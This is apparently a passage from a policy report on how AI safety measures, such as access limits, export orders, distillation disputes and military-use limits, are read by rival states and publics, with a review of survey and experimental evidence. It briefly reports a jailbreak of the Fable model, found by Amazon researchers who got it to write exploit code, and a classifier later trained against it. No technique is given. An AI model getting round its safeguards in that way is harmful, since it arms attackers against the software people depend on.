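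These Europeans thought the model was dangerous and wanted to be among those preparing for it. None accused Anthropic of inventing the danger, so they saw the measure as defensive but objected to its terms. Anthropic later widened access. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join the programme, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes invitations to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic may have planned this gradual expansion from the start, or it may have been responding to two months of complaints.

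China had no named partner. In its May essay, Anthropic quoted an unnamed Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" that the other side had acquired while China was still sharpening its swords. Anthropic used the remark to argue for tighter controls on China, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese experts generally thought. Anthropic also warned in the essay that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A Chinese official can apply the same reasoning to the American companies and agencies that have Mythos now.

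### The order against foreign nationals

The next access limit came from the American government. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei, ordering the company to stop giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world unless it had a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so for the first two weeks it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

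Officials gave two reasons for suspending access. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter expressed the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials also told the company that they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The two reasons are related, because a foreign spy would gain more from Fable if its safeguards did not work.

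Anthropic later traced the jailbreak to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code. If that result is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

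Lutnick's order was broader than his legal justification for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about military intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. He did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

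It is also unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. A user abroad sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because users could distil the model. But existing rules do not treat finished software this way, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review concludes that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

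Some Americans doubted that foreigners were the real target. The Trump administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes his complaint that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from the British.

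Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, it should expect a government to believe it. His point applies to most safety warnings. Anthropic had justified its caution by describing what Mythos could do, and that description also gave officials a reason to treat the model as a strategic asset.

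America's allies objected to being treated like its rivals. Regnier agreed that the new models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns" but said that measures to deal with them "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option, Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). European politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, of France's centrist Renaissance party, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders called for Europe to have its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

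These reactions are a mild version of the security dilemma. The allies saw that the United States could cut them off without warning and wanted to depend on it less, though they did not think it was about to attack them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. An order meant to keep American AI away from Chinese spies could therefore have helped Chinese AI companies find customers.

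The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he included their foreign employees. Foreign partners had to wait while these organisations regained access. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

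By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warning of jailbreaks. Lutnick let foreigners back after 18 days, which he would have had little reason to do if he had wanted to keep them out permanently. The outcome is consistent with a worry about security, and at least as consistent with a wish for more control over Anthropic.

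American officials made the order harder to defend abroad, because foreign officials could quote their statements as evidence that the measure was about power. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A White House spokesman defended the policy to Axios by saying that Trump was committed to "ensuring America's technological dominance".

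### Chinese ownership and the distillation dispute

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the company had tightened its own rules on China that September. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, and it now also refused companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities headquartered there. Chhabra said Anthropic was the only leading AI company to go this far.

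The rule closes an obvious loophole, since a Chinese AI company could otherwise get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. But it also applies to Chinese-owned companies that have never trained a model, regardless of what they want to do with one. Chhabra presented the rule as part of a company's duty to put American national security first. He told the senators that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible", so the competitive motive would be clear to a Chinese reader.

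Distillation is one of Anthropic's main reasons for wanting to deny Chinese AI companies access to its models. A company can distill a model without stealing its weights, but it needs enough access to ask the model a huge number of questions. Each question may look ordinary, so the developer has to spot the pattern across many accounts.

The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, in their September 2026 advisory on distillation. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes the charge of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale".

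China's foreign and commerce ministries both replied on 9 September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness, and called for the two countries to cooperate. The commerce ministry responded more angrily. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use to learn from one another. It accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and of double standards, because American companies had themselves admitted distilling Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

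The ministry called the accusations groundless but also defended the practice as normal. It is unclear whether the ministry was denying that the six companies had copied American models or that copying them was wrong.

The first security argument against distillation is that American export controls on chips achieve less if a company can make up for the shortage by copying another company's model. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. A copied model may also lack the original's guardrails, because the copier chooses which answers to train on.

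Anthropic also thinks that stopping both distillation and chip smuggling could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With a lead that size, it argues, companies would be less likely to skip safety tests than in a close race, and talks with China about safety would have better prospects. Amodei made much the same argument in September when he called for tighter controls.

The charge of double standards is weaker than it looks, because the American companies had a permission that the Chinese ones lacked. As the ministry itself said, Chinese companies publish open models for companies around the world to use, while Anthropic does not offer its models to Chinese companies. But permission is a question of property and has little to do with safety. Chhabra complained that Chinese laboratories "freeload" on American investment and extract trade secrets, a complaint that a company could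 also make about someone who copied a harmless product.

The charge of monopoly is wrong if taken literally, because several American companies compete to build the best models and Chinese companies are close behind. It is more persuasive as a description of Anthropic's goal for the United States, a lead that China cannot close. The charge is strongest against the ownership ban, which shuts out Chinese-owned firms whatever they do, and weakest against a rule that blocks anyone who sends millions of suspicious questions, since that rule would stop an American copier too. The ministry's complaint would be much weaker if American agencies pursued American copiers as hard as Chinese ones.

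### Anthropic's limits on its own government

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department began over limits on how the department could use its models. The department wanted AI suppliers to accept contracts that let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and refused to sign without them. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts. Kahn, who sets out these events, reported in June that Anthropic was challenging the designation in federal court.

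The government and Anthropic described the limits differently. The phrase "any lawful purpose" makes the law the only limit and leaves officials to decide what to do within it. On this view, a supplier that adds conditions is taking a decision that belongs to an elected government. The official label "supply chain risk" goes further and treats Anthropic's guardrails as a danger to the armed forces that depend on the company. Anthropic saw them as two narrow exceptions for uses it considered too dangerous. Freifeld and Shepardson call the government's response retaliation, which implies punishment rather than the security judgement implied by the official label.

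Trump and his advisers also made the dispute personal and political. Fortune (2026) quotes Trump calling Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that suited it. In September, Chinese commentators similarly said that Amodei's warnings served Anthropic's business.

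Both sides had a reasonable argument. A commander can't easily rely on a tool if its maker may object to a lawful operation halfway through. But legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could read millions of messages at once, so a use may be lawful only because nobody thought to forbid it.

The two exceptions also protect different people. A limit on domestic surveillance protects only people in the United States, while a limit on autonomous weapons protects anyone who might face them in a war, including Chinese soldiers, so Beijing has more reason to welcome the second. But it offers Beijing little reassurance, because the government responded by dropping Anthropic and could look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Anthropic gave up government business for its position, which is credible evidence of the company's intentions but almost none of the United States' intentions.

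Anthropic was also not trying to keep its models out of the military altogether. Chhabra had told the Senate three months earlier that the armed forces and intelligence agencies needed the best that every leading American AI company could offer. A Chinese planner who read his testimony alongside reports of the dispute would see a company that wanted to strengthen the American military, subject to two restrictions.

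In March the administration penalised Anthropic for limiting its models too much, and in June it ordered the company to limit them more. Both actions could be explained by hostility to Anthropic or by a belief that the government should decide who uses powerful AI and for what. In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and open process set out in law.

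### When China limits its own AI

The Chinese government also puts guardrails on AI, partly for reasons that few Western governments would share. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, published in *The British Journal of Politics and International Relations*, Zeng (2025) finds that the success of OpenAI's chatbot made the government fear both that China was falling behind in a technology that mattered for its competition with the United States and that the chatbot could threaten the country's ideology and the security of its regime. The government responded with rules for generative AI that were meant to keep order at home while Chinese companies built up their own abilities.

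At home, Chinese officials can present these rules as defensive. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, counted threats to political and ideological security among the dangers of AI. But calling all these rules safety measures hides the difference between rules that protect users, such as a ban on chatbots helping swindlers, and rules that protect the Communist Party from users, such as a ban on chatbots criticising the party.

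Foreign readers tend to notice the political limits on Chinese models. Anthropic cites censorship and the repression of dissidents as reasons China should not lead in AI, and CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating party narratives. Limits that Beijing regards as a precaution thus become part of the American case against Chinese AI.

The rules take nothing directly from American companies, so they are not offensive in the way a ban on selling chips might be. They matter more abroad when Chinese models become popular there. Chhabra warned that the country whose models spread most widely would influence whether AI advanced democratic or authoritarian values. Chinese officials can make a similar argument about the United States, where a cabinet secretary publicly praised a chatbot's alignment with American interests before it went back on sale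 worldwide.

Zeng argues that China's response to ChatGPT, together with DeepSeek's technical success, alarmed the United States and intensified the race. This fits the security dilemma, but it is hard to say how much China's chatbot rules contributed to the alarm, because DeepSeek would probably have alarmed Americans even without them. Zeng's explanation of why Beijing saw a foreign chatbot as a threat is more convincing than the argument that Beijing's guardrails made people in Washington feel less safe.

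## What do surveys show about how publics and officials see safety measures?

A pollster could ask Americans whether they support a six-month pause in AI training, or whether they would still support it if it let China take the lead. She could also ask why they think the companies are pausing, and offer answers such as preventing an accident, hurting competitors or winning favour with the government.

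People may support or oppose a safety measure whatever they think of its motive. One voter may back a pause because she thinks it will protect her, while suspecting that the companies want to shut out smaller rivals. Another may think the companies are sincere but oppose the pause because he expects China to take advantage of it. Only a question about motive directly shows whether people see a measure as offensive or defensive, and no published survey appears to include one about a rival country's pause, capability evaluation or guardrail. Pollsters have asked mostly about support, and a little about what people would give up.

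### Support with no price attached

Americans want more control over AI by large margins when the question mentions no trade-offs. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April and found that 48 per cent wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27 per cent somewhat more. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent thought it had done too much. Only 5 per cent expected AI to be good for relations between the United States and China.

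The latest national poll on the subject appears to be one the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC carried out in late September 2026, after Amodei's essay and Trump's attack on the calls to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

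About 8 in 10 people in the same poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, addressed that choice in an interview with a reporter, saying she couldn't understand why Americans had to do something because China was doing it.

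Headlines sometimes present separate survey ratings as if respondents had chosen between them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a March poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI threatens their work. Guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America should lead China in technology. The comparison suggests that the pollsters asked about each of these separately, in which case a respondent could have agreed with all of them.

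A pause also looks different depending on which country people think is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent called the two about equal and 33 per cent were unsure. In May, by contrast, the American government's testers had put the best Chinese model about eight months behind. Chatbot users were a little more likely than other people to think the United States was ahead, but no more or less likely to think China was.

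Americans who believe that China leads in AI cannot see an American pause as restraint by the leading country. They might think a pause would put the United States further behind, or that it would do no harm because the race is already lost. Pew did not ask which view respondents held, but 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The share was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats.

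### When the question mentions China

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It calls its research independent, but the title of its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), makes its intended message fairly clear. According to one chart's heading, every oversight measure tested won the support of at least 65 per cent of Republicans. The chart leaves out government-led safety standards, which 61 per cent of Republicans chose, and shared international standards, which 49 per cent supported, though both figures appear elsewhere in the report.

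The figures below come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute published every question in full, which makes its results unusually easy to check. In each pair, the first number is the percentage who chose or supported the policy, and the second is the percentage who chose the alternative or opposed it.

| Policy | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
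| Focus on safety review, rather than on helping companies move quickly | 69–19 | 74–18 | 62–23 | 70–16 |
| Develop shared safety standards with other countries | 55–26 | 55–28 | 49–33 | 60–16 |
| Limit the sharing of AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | 64–16 | 61–19 | 72–13 | 59–17 |
| Keep AI from enemies and keep America's advantage, rather than give developers freedom | 71–17 | 77–15 | 74–15 | 63–21 |

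A voter who cares only about beating China could consistently choose safety review in the first row's question, even though the question seems to contrast safety with winning. Its introduction describes some leaders who want the government to help American companies "innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors", and some officials who worry that advanced models "could create serious national security risks if released without review". The case for review is therefore also based on national security, and neither of the two policies offered mentions losing ground to anyone.

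The question about shared standards mentions China, but only as an adversary outside the agreement. Voters read supporters' argument for "coordinating with allies" and opponents' warning that agreements could "slow down progress while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". A majority still supported working with other countries. This does not show that Americans would accept a deal that included China, which Amodei's proposal for a global slowdown would require.

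The last row shows most clearly what polls can miss, because it combines keeping powerful AI away from enemies, which many people would call defensive, with "maintaining America's strategic advantage", which a rival would probably call offensive. The 71 per cent who chose this option could have wanted either aim or both, and pollsters would have had to ask about each separately to find out.

The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April more directly what they would give up. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz, who works for the company, does not give the percentages or the exact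 question, and directs readers to sign up for the company's data service to see the full data.

In the company's February survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70 per cent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected the change to be bad than good. That may help explain why voters want rules, but the survey did not measure what they would give up for them.

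In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities in every party group supported stricter AI rules, even if the rules made American companies less competitive. Majorities also wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's development of it. Many American voters thus want both caution at home and restrictions on China, a combination Amodei later proposed.

A Chinese official could correctly cite these polls as evidence that Americans want to hold China back, but not as evidence that voters want safety rules for that purpose. Voters who saw the rules as a weapon against China would presumably stop supporting them on hearing that they might give China the lead, and most voters in the April survey did not. This is indirect evidence of voters' own motives, and it offers little insight into what they think motivates companies or governments.

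These questions also did not specify how much of its lead America would lose. A voter could accept a pause that used up part of the lead but reject one that used up all of it, and answers to a question about "ceding the lead" would not show that difference.

### How wording changes the answer

In its survey, the AI Policy Institute asked voters two questions about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than any in existence until research had shown that it would be safe. This was the survey's closest option to a pause, and neither question mentioned China. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but they preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban by 66 to 21 per cent. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both truthfully cite a majority in their favour.

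The institute found a smaller effect when it asked about data centres. Support for banning them locally was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. The institute sensibly interprets support for a ban, when the alternative is no AI rules, as a refusal to leave AI ungoverned.

Mentioning China can also change people's views. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, the share of respondents who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33 per cent after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but 50 per cent still preferred limits. Only 4 per cent in the same survey placed a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. Doubting that a government will comply is close to judging its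 intentions, though people may expect it to cheat out of fear as well as ambition.

Whether a survey offers a neutral answer matters at least as much. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports an April 2025 survey of 1,000 adults that asked about restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI. About 40 per cent approved, 17 per cent disapproved and 44 per cent were neutral. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, which offered "not sure" but no neutral answer, 64 per cent supported limits on sharing AI and 16 per cent opposed them. Because opposition was almost the same in both surveys, much of the support for restrictions may come from people with no strong view. But the surveys also differed in date, sample and wording, and the institute's question also mentioned Russia and other adversaries.

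The party differences are also uncertain. The institute's margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample, which included only about 340 Republicans and 350 Democrats. If the same weighting problems affected each group, a gap between the parties of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gap on safety review is probably real, but the 6-point gap on shared standards may not be. The institute also recruited from people who had signed up for online panels, and they may differ from other voters in ways that a margin of error doesn't cover.

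Republicans and Democrats differ much more over China than over AI safety. American Compass (2026), a think tank critical of free trade with China, asked 1,000 people in May whether America's close economic relationship with China had been good or bad. About 78 per cent of Democrats called it good on balance, compared with 42 per cent of Republicans. Questions that present AI safety as competition with China may therefore divide the parties more than questions about safety alone.

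### Fear of China and trust in partnerships

People who fear that China will lead in AI do not always want national control of the technology. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 per cent rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or higher. The same share rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and 78 per cent did so for the importance of monitoring the most capable systems.

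The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues see this as openness to cooperative governance, but a partnership between the US government and American companies is a very different kind of cooperation from one between countries. Respondents who chose a multinational partnership also did not have to say whether China should belong to it.

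To see how fear of China affected these choices, the researchers estimated an equation for each arrangement:

ln(P(arrangement) / P(none of the above)) = a + b × concern about China + other factors

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that someone would choose the arrangement over "none of the above". A positive b means that more concerned people were more likely to choose it. For the American government, b was 0.135, so each extra point of concern multiplied the odds by about 1.14. Someone who rated their concern at 10 had about 3.4 times the odds of someone who rated it at 1, if their other answers and background were the same. The same comparison for private firms gives a ratio of about 2.6. For multinational partnerships, b was slightly negative, but too close to zero to count as an effect.

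People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose multinational partnerships, with the odds rising by about 23 per cent for each point, while those who feared China more tended to favour American control. Sargent and colleagues say that the link between wanting oversight and choosing partnerships holds even among people who see AI as a national competition. They did not test this, because they estimated a single effect across all respondents and did not check whether it differed among those who feared China most.

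### Guardrails as control at home

Pollsters have come closest to asking about motive when they asked people about their own government. *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an essay by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, describes a poll that FIRE carried out in May 2025. In it, 69 per cent of respondents were at least moderately worried that officials could use AI rules, which are meant to protect the public, to silence their critics.

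The same public wants more regulation. If Annenberg's 65 per cent who thought the government had done too little and FIRE's 69 per cent applied to the same people, at least 34 per cent would hold both views. This is only an illustration, because the surveys were about a year apart and used different samples. But it shows why support for a measure is poor evidence that people trust whoever is behind it.

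FIRE's figure probably overstates the suspicion. Its question suggested a specific abuse that some respondents may never have considered, and the total includes people who were only moderately concerned. The poll also asked what officials might do with the rules, not why they made them. A voter could think today's officials are sincere but fear what their successors would do, much as a rival government might fear a change of president. FIRE and the essay's author, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, both campaign against restrictions on speech, so they have an interest in showing that people distrust regulators.

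Their own evidence is mixed, however. On a question about politics in the same poll, 47 per cent put protecting free speech first, even if that meant tolerating some deception, while 41 per cent put protecting people from misinformation first. Fear of censorship at home also does not show how Americans would interpret a foreign guardrail. An American who thinks China's chatbot rules exist to silence dissidents might condemn them without feeling any less safe.

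### What national security practitioners think

Surveys of officials are much rarer. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners between 30 April and 15 July on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included retired generals, diplomats and former White House staff. The institute promised them confidentiality, so they had less reason than a spokesperson to defend official policy.

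The survey participants are not a representative sample. The institute that ran the survey sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and paid $150 for a completed survey. People already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, supported the project.

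The practitioners were divided on how to balance speed and safety, with 38 per cent choosing a balanced approach, 32 per cent favouring safety and 29 per cent favouring speed. Only 2 per cent strongly prioritised speed, compared with 12 per cent who strongly prioritised safety. In their written answers, some stressed winning the competition, while others would have moved resources to arms control even if that reduced capability.

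A clearer majority, 61 per cent, wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. But respondents had little confidence in cooperation to prevent catastrophe. Of the methods they rated, they thought international coordination was the least effective and testing models the most effective. This suggests that many would like agreements but would rather rely on measures their own side can carry out. Support for an agreement on weapons also does not necessarily mean support for a pause in training.

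In the RAND model, restraint can last only if each country knows that the other also fears losing control of AI. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or more. A Chinese analyst who read the report would have some evidence that experienced Americans take the danger seriously, but would also see that 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, and that the possible erosion of American superiority was one of the military risks that worried them most.

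Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China, 7 per cent expected it to reduce the risk, and 27 per cent were uncertain. Most of the rest gave their own answers, generally that it would depend on things like how the countries used AI and which one had the advantage.

The report's introduction refers to Jervis's work on misperception, but none of the survey's published findings appears to cover how practitioners would interpret a Chinese pause or safety test. The expectation of more escalation is consistent with a security dilemma, but also with one side actually being aggressive.

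### Hawks, risk and military AI in nine countries

The best cross-national evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of military AI that used a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to invent an explanation for the results afterwards.

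Respondents judged six uses of military AI. Three involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the AI either advised people, acted with a person involved or acted alone. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated. In all nine countries, respondents liked fully autonomous lethal force least.

Hawkish respondents, who were more willing to see military force as legitimate or necessary, were more supportive of military AI, as the researchers expected. The researchers also expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive, but found the opposite. They suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A person who thinks AI is dangerous may conclude that their country needs it, especially if its enemies will have it.

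If this explanation is right, fear of AI will not always produce support for restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint because of dangers from the race itself, such as losing control of the system. But someone who mainly fears an enemy's AI has a reason to want their own side to build more. Polls that measure only whether people are worried about AI don't separate these two fears.

The finding is only an association, and another possible explanation is that people who think AI is powerful see both its risks and its military value. The study measured support for weapons and other military tools, so it does not establish whether hawks would oppose a pause or see a rival's pause as a trick. They might even welcome a rival's pause because it would weaken an opponent.

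### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Outside the United States, surveys offer more evidence about guardrails than about pauses. The Future of Free Speech polled people in 33 countries and found no country where a majority supported letting AI produce content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. In every country except Taiwan, the most popular option for regulating AI was for governments and technology companies to share the job. Wide support for limits on what chatbots say does not show how people would judge a restriction on who can use a powerful hacking model.

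Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports a global poll by the British research firm Public First, which found that much of the world saw China overtaking the United States as the leading AI power. Someone who thinks China is already winning might see an American company's pause as less generous, suspecting that the Americans want a break because they are losing, but see a Chinese pause as a real sacrifice. The poll's reported findings concern standing in AI, not safety measures, so these reactions are only possibilities.

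The nine-country study included respondents in China but had no question about what they thought of American safety measures. No survey of Chinese officials comparable to the American one appears to exist.

Even a well-designed Chinese survey would be hard to interpret. Respondents may doubt that their answers are anonymous, and polling firms that need to stay on good terms with the authorities may avoid some questions. Censorship also affects what people know. Someone who has read about Amodei's essay only in the Global Times may sincerely call it a Cold War plan, but her answer partly reflects which newspapers she can read.

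In an invented example, 70 per cent of Chinese respondents tell a pollster that an American pause is a trick. If everyone answered honestly, 70 per cent believe it. But the pollster would get the same result if only 40 per cent believed it and half of the other 60 per cent gave the safe answer.

Some comparisons are less affected by this problem. A Chinese respondent who wanted to sound loyal could have approved of every military use of AI equally. Respondents in China, like those elsewhere, were instead least willing to support fully autonomous killing, and this difference is more informative than their overall level of support. Similarly, if many Chinese respondents called an American pause sincere after state newspapers had called it a trick, that would be stronger evidence of what they believed than any majority that agreed with the newspapers.

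## What do experiments show about how people judge a rival's restraint?

An ordinary poll can show that two opinions go together, but seldom why. For example, the nine-country survey found a link between seeing risk in AI and supporting military AI. That link has more than one possible explanation, and asking more people the same questions would not settle which is right.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a pollster tosses a coin for each of 1,000 respondents to decide whether they read that the United States or China has paused AI training for three months. The pollster then asks everyone whether the pause is meant to prevent harm. Because only the coin decided who read what, the two groups should contain about the same share of hawks, chatbot users and people who distrust companies. If 60 per cent of one group say yes and 40 per cent of the other, the name of the country almost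 certainly made the difference, though a gap of three points could easily be luck.

Even a well-run experiment measures only how people respond to a paragraph they read on a screen. People judging a real pause would also see politicians and newspapers argue about it for weeks.

### An experiment on the AI race from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included an experiment on a US–China arms race in their June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group read nothing more, while the others each read one of three short news articles.

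| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

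Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, one favoring cooperation with China and the other favoring more military AI. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that agreeing more with one statement always went with agreeing less with the other, and 0 would mean no relationship. Support for cooperating with China therefore barely predicted support for more military AI.

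Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This figure appears to describe how strongly people agreed, not how many changed their minds. GovAI reports no comparable rise in support for cooperation. The Hawking article warned of the same war but made little difference. The two articles used different speakers and different appeals, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

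The result could also be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, there were six tests. If none of the articles had any effect and each test had the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in four.

The cooperation statement mentioned a drawback of restraint, which many later polls did not do. But it measured views on what the United States should do, not beliefs about what China was doing. It also predates ChatGPT and Washington's sweeping controls on advanced chips. In the same survey, 46 per cent of those who rated American AI research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 per cent of those who rated China's. By June 2026, three times as many Americans told Pew that China was ahead as said the United States was. The questions differ too much to measure the change exactly, but readers would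 probably interpret an article about "staying ahead of China" differently now.

On average, respondents in 2018 put the chance of cooperation with China at 48 per cent on making AI systems follow human values and 40 per cent on preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy.

### Seeing the other side's point of view

Jervis thought governments often misjudge a rival because they cannot imagine how the rival sees them. The obvious remedy is perspective-taking, or deliberately imagining a situation as someone else sees it. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, an article about research on empathy and party loyalty, points out that the hope that this would help also shaped the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations in Washington.

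In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics to test perspective-taking as a remedy for the security dilemma. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Perspective-taking changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation.

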